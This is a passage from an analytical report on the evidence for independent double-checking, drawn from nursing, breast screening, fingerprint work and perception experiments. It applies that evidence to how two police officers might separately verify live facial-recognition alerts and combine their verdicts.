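The less experienced nurses gained nothing from having a partner. They caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which implies that as first checkers they caught only about 58 per cent. A new nurse may assume that whoever checks next will catch anything she misses. At the station, this would be a reason to worry about Adams as much as Baker, particularly if Adams is new to the job and Baker isn't.

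More experienced nurses gained a great deal, and the difference in gain between them and newer nurses is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.01). But their gain was large partly because they caught fewer errors alone than the newer nurses did. If a hospital could get its experienced nurses to check as well alone as its new ones do, it would have about half of that gain without a second nurse.

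The independent double-check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Nurses also said they couldn't check this way on a busy ward.

The trial probably overstates how well both arrangements work. It included about one planted error for every two doses, and people who keep finding errors keep looking for them. At the station, perhaps one alert in 200 is false. The trial also measured how many errors nurses caught, but not how often they questioned a correct dose. Such mistakes matter more at the station, where a wrong "no" lets a wanted man leave, than in a hospital, where a needless question takes a few minutes.

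### What happens to independence on a ward

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten the check. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85 per cent blamed interruptions, 83 per cent blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65 per cent said there was often no second nurse available. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked medicines 97 per cent of the time while preparing them, but only 80 per cent at the bedside. Colleagues were at hand in the medicine room, but someone had to fetch them to the bedside.

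Nurses skip some checks more often than others. Observers in British children's wards watched for 15 steps, and nurses double-checked 11 of them at least 90 per cent of the time. They independently checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. Calculating takes longer than reading a label, but it is the step where the nurse in the example went wrong. Two signatures on a record would not show whether the second nurse had done the calculation.

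Rank and trust also affect how well double-checking works. Junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones, and when senior nurses skipped the check, new graduates learned to skip it too. Nurses were more likely to double-check when they had little confidence in a colleague. That is sensible for an individual nurse, but it means the check weakens in teams whose members trust each other most.

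Software has had mixed effects on double-checking. In the Sydney hospital, the odds that nurses did a required double-check were 28 per cent lower when they used electronic charts instead of paper ones, perhaps because both nurses had to log on to a computer. Barcode scanners did better in two Dutch hospitals, where nurses said the scanners saved time because the system completed five of the seven checking steps.

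Hospitals have tried posters, training with feedback, and audits based on barcode records. Zhao and colleagues found that these measures got nurses to complete more double-checks, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. An increase in completed checks also doesn't show that nurses caught more errors.

### Twenty-nine errors that passed the check

The pressure is greatest in an emergency. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses treating a mannequin that represented a critically ill baby. The teams gave 180 doses and made errors in 52 of them. In 29 cases, the nurses could have caught the error because it was already there when they did their double-check, but all 29 errors reached the simulated patient.

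In 14 of the 29 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't recognise the mistake. In the other 15, they apparently didn't check that step. More thorough checking might have helped in those 15, but in the first 14 the nurses needed something that would make the mistake visible.

In the study's most serious error, doctors ordered two 32-milligram doses of an anaesthetic, but a nurse misread the line above, which gave the dose of another drug, and the team gave two doses of 160 milligrams. A colleague who worked from the chart without hearing that figure would have had a fair chance of catching the error. It would have been much harder to catch another mistake, in which doctors looked up an antiviral drug in the national formulary and prescribed the dose for the wrong condition. The syringe would match the prescription, so a second nurse who compared them would find nothing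 wrong. The right dose was on the next page, and Appelbaum and colleagues list this mistake twice, so the layout of the book may have been partly to blame.

The result shows that many errors can get past two nurses in an emergency, but it can't show what share of errors the nurses caught. Appelbaum and colleagues counted a medication error only once the patient had received the drug, so a mistake that the nurses caught and corrected in time would not have been among the 29.

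### Fewer double-checks or none

ISMP accepts much of this criticism. Its *Independent Double Checks* describes checks that have become a habit, nurses who defer to authority, and managers who add a double check after every accident instead of fixing the cause. ISMP recommends doing far fewer double checks and doing them properly. It would keep them for a few dangerous medicines, such as insulin or chemotherapy given into a vein, and for tasks that machines can't check well, such as setting an infusion pump. It considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second person for confirming the drug and the patient.

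ISMP's main objection to the sceptics is that weak studies of badly done checks don't show that good checks fail. Pfeiffer (2020), in an editorial on the review by Koyama and colleagues, also points out that very few of the studies said which actions a double-check involved. The objection is logically sound, and the 2026 trial has since supported it, because pairs who had to check independently did catch more errors. ISMP also points out that all seven studies that compared the two methods found fewer errors with double-checks. This argument is weaker, because it counts differences that could be due to chance, in studies that ISMP itself considers mostly poor.

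ISMP also cites pharmacy studies in which a second person caught 95 per cent of errors, enough to reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But pharmacy staff check prescriptions all day, often at a counter designed for it, while a nurse has to leave another patient to check a medicine.

Hospitals can require double-checks more easily than they can ensure that nurses do them well, which is a problem for ISMP. The Sydney hospital had a clear policy and a flow chart, and its nurses nearly always complied, but they checked independently only once in a hundred times. ISMP could reply that this hospital required double-checks for most medicines, a practice ISMP advises against. Nurses might do the checks properly if they had only a few each week, but none of these studies has tested that.

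Westbrook would end most compulsory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Double-checks take time, can delay pain relief and antibiotics, and often interrupt the second nurse's work, which may cause a different error. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) describes an American hospital team that set out to remove the obstacles to independent double-checks. The team found so many obstacles that it consulted the research, and was surprised to find only inconsistent evidence that the checks were worth doing.

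The most direct evidence for withdrawing double-checks comes from an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Westbrook reports no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 children. This is reassuring, but few children die of a medication error, so a real increase in deaths could be too small to detect among 4,417 patients. Error counts can also mislead if they depend on staff reports, because removing the second nurse also removes someone who might have noticed and reported the error.

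Researchers in England are preparing a stronger test. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) describe a five-year research programme, begun in January 2025, to find out whether hospitals can reduce double-checking without harming more patients. The programme's entry in the ISRCTN trials register, *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026), says double-checking costs the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. A preliminary study in six clinical services was due to run from September 2026 to April 2028. It compares errors before and after the change, without a control group, so it can show whether the change is practical but not whether it is safe. If the study goes well, a randomised trial will follow.

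*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the double-check with a check by one nurse, so the electronic system no longer requires a second signature. Newly qualified and temporary staff can do a "supported" single check, where they still do the whole check themselves but ask a colleague about one difficult part, such as a complicated sum. Cancer wards are excluded because they have their own rules for medicines.

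This resembles the optional checks in Sydney more than the compulsory ones, and it fits the 2026 trial's finding that newer nurses did better alone than as the first of two. It may still be hard to introduce, because nurses find a second check reassuring. Halligan and colleagues expect the change to worry new, foreign-trained and ethnic minority nurses most, because some of these groups face harsher discipline after an incident. The plan therefore requires hospital leaders to commit to a no-blame culture.

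### When a machine gives the first answer

In most of these studies, a nurse or doctor made the mistake that the second person was supposed to catch. At the station, the software makes the mistake, Adams is the first checker and Baker is the second. The nurse who prepares a drug is therefore more like the software than like Adams, whose role is closer to that of the colleague who checks the drug. The 2026 trial is a closer comparison because the researchers planted the errors, and both nurses were looking for mistakes that neither had made.

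The type of mistake matters even more. ISMP distinguishes errors caused by a random slip in one person's mind from errors caused by something external, such as a confusing label. A second nurse who works separately will rarely repeat a slip such as multiplying by 10 instead of 5, but a confusing label can mislead both nurses. A false face match is more like the confusing label. The software flagged the man in the grey jacket because he looks like his brother, and the likeness can also mislead Adams and Baker when they look at the pictures. Double-checks of medicines therefore probably catch a larger share of errors than a second look at a face match would.

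Nurses can also calculate the right dose from the prescription, the patient's weight and the label, so two nurses who do the sum correctly will agree. Baker instead has to judge how alike two faces are, and he may not find out afterwards whether he was right.

The practical obstacles apply more directly. Officers will be interrupted, short of staff and reluctant to contradict senior colleagues. They may also do the easy parts of the check and skip the hard one, perhaps confirming that both pictures show a man with a beard but not comparing the ears.

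Precise instructions can help checkers catch errors. ISMP cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15 per cent of these errors when the checklist didn't mention the patient's identity details, and 80 per cent when it included an instruction to verify them. The word "Verify" made no significant difference to Skitka's flight crews, but it didn't specify what to look at. A form with separate entries for comparing the ears, hairline and jaw might help Baker more than an instruction to check the match, although nobody has tested this with two officers and a live alert.

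It is also much easier to keep two officers' checks independent than two nurses'. A nurse has to find a colleague, explain what she needs and hand over the syringe, and it takes effort not to mention the dose. Software can send the same alert to Adams and Baker at once and withhold each one's answer from the other until both have replied, so a police force could get independent checks every time. The Sydney hospital, which relied on asking for them, got them 1 per cent of the time.

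## What the second checker is allowed to see

Even when the software hides Adams's answer from Baker, its own verdict could still sway Baker, because he learns it as soon as he receives an alert.

If Baker can't see what Adams decided, he can't copy her, defer to her rank, or conclude from a long run of good verdicts that she doesn't need his help. But the software's verdict could still lead both officers to see a likeness unless it is hidden too. A police force can easily hide a colleague's verdict, and several studies have tested the effect. Hiding the software's verdict is much harder, and there is less evidence on how well it works.

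### When the second person can't see the first verdict

Cymek summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control. Some checked the chemicals alone, and others checked them first or second in a team of two. When the second checker could not see the first one's results, neither loafed. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner did much less checking than people working alone, and didn't put the saved effort into their other jobs. The first checkers did not loaf in either experiment, and in both, pairs found more defects than one person.

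Seeing a partner's verdicts probably matters because it shows the second checker how good the partner is. Cymek reports that in Conte and Jacobs's error-checking task, people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. In another study, second inspectors looked for flaws in images of a copper component. Telling them that their partner was highly experienced made no difference, perhaps because they could see that the partner had found only 66 per cent of the flaws.

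Nearly all the alerts at the station may be true, so Adams could look highly reliable just by confirming every one. Baker would see a long run of correct verdicts and learn to relax, even though the run is almost no evidence of whether Adams can spot a false match.

### Two experiments with simulated mammograms

Cymek's 2024 experiments repeated the comparison with a single task. About 60 people in each experiment searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. As in the circuit-board experiment, participants sharpened a small area at a time with the mouse. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long. Those in teams learned that they would search first or second and that only the combined result would count.

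In the first experiment, second inspectors could not see their partner's work. In the second, they saw squares around the letters that the first inspector had supposedly found. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and missing from the last quarter, as if the first inspector had become tired. The table therefore uses only the last quarter of the second experiment.

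| Share of targets found | Second inspector saw no marks | Second inspector saw marks |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| First inspector | 49.7% | 44.4% |
| Second inspector | 45.6% | 33.9% |
| Both inspectors combined | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Cymek's prediction for two independent solo searchers | 64.9% | 62.8% |

The first experiment showed no sign of loafing. Both inspectors uncovered as much of each image as people working alone and spent about as long on it.

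In the second experiment, second inspectors spent an average of 7.02 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.89, and people working alone 7.62. Neither first nor second inspectors differed significantly from people working alone, so part of the gap between the two may come from first inspectors working harder because a colleague would see their marks. Second inspectors were also slightly less inclined to say they had worked as hard as they would have alone. Cymek suspects they had consciously decided to do only a quick check.

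Compared with the predictions for independent checkers, the pairs did even better than the table suggests, because both predictions are too high. With Cymek's reported averages, the formula gives 63.7 per cent for the first experiment. The prediction for the second experiment uses the solo searchers' average over the whole session, but they found fewer targets in the last quarter, and for that quarter alone the formula gives 58.6 per cent.

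The partners' misses were roughly independent, so this result is not evidence that they were especially good at covering each other's mistakes. In the first experiment, each inspector happened to find more targets than the solo searchers did. Two independent people with the inspectors' own scores would have found 72.6 per cent, slightly more than the pairs' 70.9. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 63.3 per cent, slightly less than the pairs' 67.3. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

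### Does loafing still cancel the benefit?

These results weaken the claim that loafing cancels the benefit of a second checker. The claim comes mainly from experiments such as *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, in which partners monitored an automated plant at the same time. In all four newer experiments, one person checked after the other, and pairs did better than people working alone even when the second person made less effort.

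The search for letters was also hard, so each partner could slacken more before the pair lost its advantage over one person working alone. By the break-even formula, each partner's detection rate could have fallen by over 40 per cent before that happened. In the second experiment, the second inspectors' rate was only 5 per cent below that of people working alone.

Hiding the first verdict can't be the whole explanation, because the partners in the earlier plant experiments couldn't see each other's checks either, and they still loafed. Distraction from other jobs can't explain the difference either, since participants in the 2022 experiments also had other jobs. People may feel more responsible for their own step than for half of a shared monitoring task, or the contrast may be due to chance in small samples. Nurses in the 2026 hospital trial also slackened when they checked first in a pair,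 even though they checked independently. Hiding Adams's verdict gives Baker less reason to slacken, but Baker still knows that Adams is checking too.

The 2024 experiments also differ from the station in ways that probably make the second checker look more effective. No machine had given an answer before either person looked. Nobody worked in a real pair, and Cymek combined the scores of separate participants afterwards. In the second experiment, this paired first inspectors who had found fewer than half of the targets with second inspectors who had been reacting to a nearly perfect partner. Real second inspectors might have worked harder after seeing how much their partner missed.

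The scripted partner also never marked an F or a harmless patch by mistake, so second inspectors never had to reject a wrong mark. At the station, Adams's "yes" to a false match is a wrong mark of this kind, and the experiment can't show how Baker would respond to it.

### What radiologists copy

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The computer system can hide the first reader's opinion from the second by displaying only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared results for 1.1 million women at 43 centres. The second reader could not see the first opinion in about a third of cases.

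When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 69.8 per cent of the time without seeing that opinion and 74.7 per cent of the time after seeing it. Seeing the opinion therefore reduced disagreement by about a sixth. But when the first reader had found nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3 per cent of the women whether or not they had seen the first reader's opinion.

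Copying a recall is a problem in England because a case can skip the third opinion when both readers agree. When the second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict, clinics recalled slightly fewer women (3.96 per cent, against 4.16 per cent when the verdict was visible), and a slightly larger share of the women recalled had cancer. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

The clinics were not part of an experiment on hiding verdicts, so they may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their verdict, and copying can't explain this because they had no earlier verdict to copy. Those clinics may have had more experienced staff, or people may be more willing to recall a woman when a colleague will see their answer. It is harder to find another explanation for the copying by second readers, because seeing the first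 verdict made a difference to their decisions only when that verdict was to recall.

The station's unanimity rule works more like a Dutch screening programme that Cooper and colleagues describe, in which one reader's concern was enough to send a woman for tests, just as one officer's "no" is enough to prevent a stop. When second readers could not see the first verdict, the programme caught 83 per cent of cancers, compared with 76 per cent when they could. With the first verdict hidden, it also sent more healthy women for tests, 2.6 per cent of those screened compared with 2.2 per cent. At the station, hiding Adams's verdict might prevent more wrongful stops but let more wanted people go.

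*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screenings in which neither reader relied on the other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, but to do so they recalled 612 more women, 530 of whom did not have cancer. That may be a reasonable trade-off in medicine, since a missed cancer can kill. A police force would have to decide how many missed suspects it would accept to prevent one wrongful stop.

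### A respected colleague's opinion

Baker may be particularly reluctant to disagree if Adams has a reputation for recognising faces. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched short security videos of a man in a corridor. Before seeing a photograph, they read that a super-recogniser had said it matched the man, that a super-recogniser had said it did not, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. The statements were right half the time.

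When people weren't shown the super-recogniser's opinion, they correctly rejected a photograph of someone else 79 per cent of the time. Seeing a wrong "match" lowered this to 76 per cent, which could be chance. Seeing a wrong "no match" had a larger effect, reducing correct acceptances of the right man from 82 to 76 per cent. At the station, that second effect wouldn't change the outcome, because Adams's "no" would already have stopped the police.

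People who scored well on a face memory test were swayed as much as everyone else. Curley and colleagues conclude that skill gives no protection against bad advice, but their evidence is weak. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, and test scores didn't predict overall accuracy with the videos, so the test can't show whether people who are good at the task are harder to sway.

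### Looking over an answer or producing a new one

Hiding the first answer also means the second checker has to work it out again, when they might otherwise only look it over.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students type 30 sheets of data into a computer. Some entered everything twice so that mismatches could be found. Others entered it once and checked it by eye, and a third group entered it once without that check. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Two-thirds of the people who checked by eye got a wrong value for a common statistic because of errors they had missed.

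Double entry works so well because people seldom make the same typing error twice, so the two entries will usually differ even if nobody notices the error. Two officers' separate verdicts on a face can also differ when one is wrong, but the gain will be much smaller because the same likeness can fool both.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify simulated trains heading along the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated. Interruptions, which nurses often blame for poor checks, had no detectable effect.

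This supports the Council's decision to add "separately" to the Act. It doesn't show how either kind of pair compares with one person. It also doesn't contradict Dowsett and Burton's finding that pairs who discussed faces did better than individuals, because they didn't compare those pairs with independent pairs.

### What the request gives away

Even if the software shows Baker neither a score nor Adams's answer, he can infer her answer if he receives only the matches she has confirmed. Sending him every alert, including those she has rejected, prevents this.

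Having Baker check every match adds little work. In the earlier example of 1,000 matches with 100 false ones, Adams rejects 70 false matches and 45 true ones. Baker would check all 1,000 instead of the 885 Adams confirmed, or 13 per cent more. With a share of false alerts like the Metropolitan Police's, she would check about 6 per cent more. The extra checks can't change what the police do, because Adams's "no" is final, but they stop Baker from treating each request as a sign that Adams said yes. They also give the force a record of which mistakes the two officers share.

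Fingerprint laboratories face the same problem if they ask for a second opinion only when the first examiner finds a match. *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes how the US Army's crime laboratory avoided it for six months by having a second examiner verify every comparison in real casework, whatever the first had concluded. The second examiner received the prints but not the first examiner's notes or conclusion. The laboratory also withheld whether the known prints had come from a database search or belonged to a victim. Afterwards the two examiners compared their conclusions and settled any conflict.

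The Army laboratory thus hid both the machine's result and the colleague's. It could do so because its ordinary work included prints from several sources and comparisons that did not match. At the station, every pair of pictures Baker sees comes from an alert, so Baker would know the system had flagged a possible match even if the words "possible match" were withheld.

Even in fingerprint work, it is unclear how much blind verification improves accuracy. Wortman, who measured how much of examiners' time it takes, notes a surprising lack of data on how it affects real cases. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested 109 American examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew. The examiners made 42 wrong identifications when working alone. The researchers sent 17 of these to other examiners for ordinary verification,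 and none of those examiners repeated the mistakes.

That is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to rule out a true failure rate of 16 per cent. Many of the original mistakes also looked clerical, such as recording the wrong person, and a second examiner rarely repeats such a slip. The ordinary verifiers were not blind either, because they were asked to agree or disagree with a reported conclusion.

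In what the researchers called the biased condition, examiners saw two earlier conclusions instead of one. They accepted 3.5 per cent of the wrong identifications and agreed with 73.0 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 94.2 per cent of correct ones in the ordinary condition. If two earlier verdicts simply made people agree, agreement with correct identifications should have risen. But the two groups received different prints, and the biased group's may have been harder, so the comparison can't reliably show how much an earlier verdict influences a fingerprint examiner.

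### Judging the faces before seeing the score

Baker may have to know that the software found a match, but he doesn't have to know the other details from the start. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, show why the order in which he sees the information could matter. Even when their simulated system made mistakes only on the easiest pairs, which people judged with over 89 per cent accuracy, participants who saw its verdicts often failed to correct it. The pictures contained enough information to catch those errors, so a checker who reached a verdict before seeing the system's might have caught more of them.

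Forensic scientists have a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, a fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's prints. The examiner can then make only limited changes to that first analysis and must document them.

Working in this order is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner notices a feature in the suspect's print and then "finds" it in a smudge from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this order partly because an official inquiry had examined the role of circular reasoning in the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The FBI had used a fingerprint to wrongly link him to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

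An expanded version of the procedure also sets the order in which examiners see the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they should start with whatever is least likely to bias them, most objective and most relevant. They should never see information that is irrelevant to the task.

At the station, Baker would first see only the camera frame of the man in the grey jacket. He would note the shape of the ears and hairline, and the shadow covering the jaw. Then he would see the police photograph and record his verdict. The software would show him its score and Adams's answer only after that. If Baker then changed his mind, the log would show his original verdict and what he had learned since.

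The first step might help even with the two brothers. An officer who has already written that he can't see the jaw is less likely to imagine a matching one, and may realise that the pictures don't show enough for a "yes". But the procedure can't reveal the jaw. It would also take extra time while the man walks towards his train, so it suits detectives searching with a still picture better than officers on a platform.

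Showing Baker the score after he has made his decision is also safer than never showing it. He might want to know if a match only just cleared the threshold, since it deserves more doubt than one far above it. To stop a high score from swaying him, the force could then let him change a "yes" to a "no", but not a "no" to a "yes".

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how confidence scores affect people's judgement. They showed 149 volunteers a picture of a robber alongside three innocent candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. They randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

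| Score shown | Average similarity rating, out of 7 | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how alike the faces seemed to the volunteers but not whom they chose. About three-quarters of the volunteers picked one of the innocent men, and they picked the man with the lowest score almost as often as the man with the highest. Hiding the scores would probably have prevented few of these wrong picks. The greater danger was that the volunteers expected the culprit to be in the list.

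Personal details had more effect. In a second task with different faces, each candidate came with a randomly assigned biographical detail. Of the volunteers who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man with a record of similar crimes and 23 per cent chose the man who had served in the military. At the station, this would be a reason to hide the words "wanted for assault" until Baker had judged the faces. However, this task used Black men's faces and the other used white men's, so the type of information may not explain the difference between the tasks. Most volunteers also failed a simple attention check, which may have weakened both effects.

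A candidate's position in a list can bias professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, and were more likely to call it a match whether or not it was one.

Shuffling the list removes this cue, and hiding the scores prevents examiners from working out the original order. But the order is useful, because good software usually puts the right person first, as in the Idemia test. With a shuffled list of 200, a detective would examine about 100 faces on average before reaching that person, and longer lists make people less accurate. A force could shuffle only the first ten faces, which would keep most of the benefit of the ranking while hiding which face the software ranked first.

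None of this would change much for live alerts, which have no list to shuffle.

### Adding pairs that don't match

To hide that the software found a match, the force also has to send Baker some pairs that the software didn't match. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people known to be innocent, for example because they died before the crime. For a live camera, the force could use people who were in prison that day.

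Planting false matches here is meant to make Baker less sure of the answer before he looks, whereas the earlier proposal used them to score officers. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of false alerts, he could expect more than 99 alerts in 100 to be right. Adding one false match for every ten alerts would make about 10 per cent of the pairs false matches. Adding one for every alert would raise the share to about half but double the work.

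The added faces must be close lookalikes. If they are plainly different from the person in the camera frame, Baker will soon learn that every plausible pair comes from a real alert. Timing can also reveal which alerts are real. If an alert reaches him while his colleagues are hurrying towards a passenger, he will know it is real, whatever the screen shows. An officer in a control room, away from the crowd, would have fewer such clues.

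More doubt can also lead checkers to miss true matches. Frequent mismatches may be one reason the volunteers in Edakoth's experiment failed to recognise so many. The best proportion of mismatches depends on how a force weighs wrongful stops against missed suspects. Stewart and Kukucka did not test their proposal.

### Putting the candidate in a line-up

A line-up goes further by removing the "confirm" button. Baker would see the camera frame beside six police photographs, without knowing which photograph had set off the alert. He would have to pick the one that shows the man in the frame or answer that none of them does. Forensic scientists call this an evidence line-up, and the five photographs that did not set off the alert are foils.

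Stewart and Kukucka point out that ordinary search results look like a line-up but lack its main safeguard, foils who are known to be innocent. Every face in the results is a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong. If the foils are people who could not have been at the station, Baker is clearly wrong whenever he picks one.

Line-ups also make loafing harder. When officers are only asked to confirm a match, one who presses "confirm" without looking passes every false match. In a line-up, an officer who picks a photograph at random chooses the software's candidate one time in six, and two officers doing so separately would both choose it only one time in 36. The force would soon notice the guessing because these officers would often choose people who were in prison.

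The foils have to resemble the man in the frame as closely as the software's candidate does. Otherwise the candidate stands out, as Robert Williams probably did in the Detroit line-up. The force could find such foils with the same kind of search. But close lookalikes also make the task harder when the alert is right, and the passport officers' poor results with lists of lookalikes suggest that many correct alerts could fail the check.

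Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding people that the culprit may not be present, and showing the faces one at a time so that they don't pick the closest match. Even then, a line-up can't protect the wanted man's brother, who looks more like the police photograph than any stranger would. An attentive officer would probably pick his face out of the six.

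## How two verdicts become one decision

If Adams and Baker can't see each other's answers, they will disagree more often, so their force needs a rule for settling disagreements. At the station, a single "no" is final. Many breast screening clinics instead send disagreements to a third reader or a meeting, and results from these clinics cover hundreds of thousands of women.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

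The force has three alternatives to the unanimity rule. Under an either-one rule, a single "yes" is enough. Under arbitration, a third officer decides when the two disagree. With discussion, the two talk until they agree.

The table applies each rule to the earlier example of 1,000 matches, 100 of them false. Every officer, including the arbitrator, catches 70 per cent of the false matches and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones, and their errors are independent.

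| | False matches that pass, out of 100 | True matches rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 30 | 45 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 88 |
| Either one suffices | 51 | 2 |
| Arbitration | 22 | 7 |
| Discussion, if the officer who is right always prevails | 9 | 2 |
| Discussion, if each is equally likely to prevail | 30 | 45 |

Compared with one officer, the either-one rule lets fewer wanted people go but causes more wrongful stops, while unanimity does the reverse. Arbitration reduces both errors, although it passes more than twice as many false matches as unanimity. The third officer would have to look at about 128 of the 1,000 matches. The figures overstate the arbitrator's accuracy, because a match that divides two officers is probably harder than most.

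Discussion can change the outcome only for the 128 matches on which Adams and Baker disagree. If they are as likely to win an argument when they are wrong as when they are right, the pair does no better than one officer. If the officer who said no usually gives way, discussion works like the either-one rule and more false matches pass. If the officer who said yes usually gives way, it works like unanimity.

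### Can people tell who is right?

In *Joint perceptual decision-making* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues tested whether pairs can work out which of them to believe. Two people sat at separate screens in a dark room and saw two displays, each for 85 milliseconds. Each display contained six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had a stronger contrast. Each person pressed a button to show which display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and then gave a joint answer.

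Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member, but pairs of very different ability did worse. Bahrami and colleagues explained this by supposing that partners tell each other how confident they feel and go with the more confident one. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each person detects small differences in contrast, the theory predicts that the pair's sensitivity will be

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

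Two equal partners should be about 1.4 times as sensitive together as either is alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than 41 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity (√2 − 1). If Adams has a sensitivity of 1 and Baker 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.27. If Baker's is 0.3, the pair's falls to 0.92, and Adams would do better alone.

Under this theory, a pair has no protection when confidence is misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes later experiments by Koriat in which pairs still relied on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer, and did worse than individuals as a result. This is a serious problem for checking false matches. A quick flash on a screen mostly produces random errors, which a partner is unlikely to share. But the man in the grey jacket really does look like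 his brother, so the more confident officer may well be the one who is wrong.

Partners also tend to match each other's level of confidence. This is reasonable if they are equally good, but otherwise it gives the weaker partner too much influence. A shared vocabulary for confidence seems to help, since Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs gained more when they expressed confidence in more similar ways. Adams and Baker might understand each other better if "fairly sure" meant the same to both.

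A computer could choose the more confident officer's answer without any discussion. Bang and colleagues (2014) tested this method in *Does interaction matter?* and found that its success depended on the partners having similar ability. When their abilities differed, discussion worked much better, though it did not fully make up for the difference.

There is also evidence that people can improve on an answer they have seen. In *Opting out in computer-supported sequential collaboration*, Mayer, Heck and Kimmerle (2025) had people make numerical judgements one after another, much as Wikipedia contributors revise each other's entries. Their answers were more accurate than independent ones, especially when people could leave the previous answer unchanged and so intervene only when they thought they knew better. Baker doesn't have that option, because the Act requires him to verify every match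 himself, and leaving Adams's "yes" unchanged would be countersigning.

### Agreeing with the senior reader

People seem to give way to experience as well as confidence. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland. The second reader could look at the first reader's opinion, and a third reader settled disagreements, as in England. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with those who had fewer.

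The records did not show when second readers had looked at the first opinion, so the study can't prove that they copied it. But some readers agreed with the same partners more often in one reading order than in the other, which is hard to explain if both readers always formed their own view.

This kind of deference can defeat arbitration, because the third person sees only recorded disagreements. Pairs with an agreement score of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbitrator than pairs with a score of 0.4. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the number of cancers found, but with 712 cancers across 81 pairs of readers, about nine per pair, they could easily have missed a link.

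### What consensus meetings do in Norway

Recalling a woman for tests is equivalent to saying "no" to a match, so the Dutch programme that recalled a woman if either reader was concerned worked like the station's unanimity rule.

Norwegian clinics take a middle course. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (probably cancer). If both give a 1, the woman isn't recalled. If either gives a higher score, the radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her, and they consult a third if they can't agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) examines the results for 487,118 women.

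Their figures show the approximate results that other rules would have produced from the same readings. The middle row shows the actual results, and the other two rows are calculated.

| Rule for recalling a woman | Women recalled | Cancers found at that screening |
|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists had a concern | 14,204 | at least 2,327 |
| The meeting decided | 19,780 | 3,024 |
| Either radiologist had a concern | 50,022 | 3,024, plus some of 394 that appeared later |

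For 697 of the cancers, or 23 per cent, only one of the two radiologists had flagged a concern. A clinic that recalled women only when both radiologists had a concern would have missed these cancers. Agreement was still a useful signal. Of the women recalled, 21 per cent had cancer when both radiologists had a concern, compared with 8 per cent when they disagreed.

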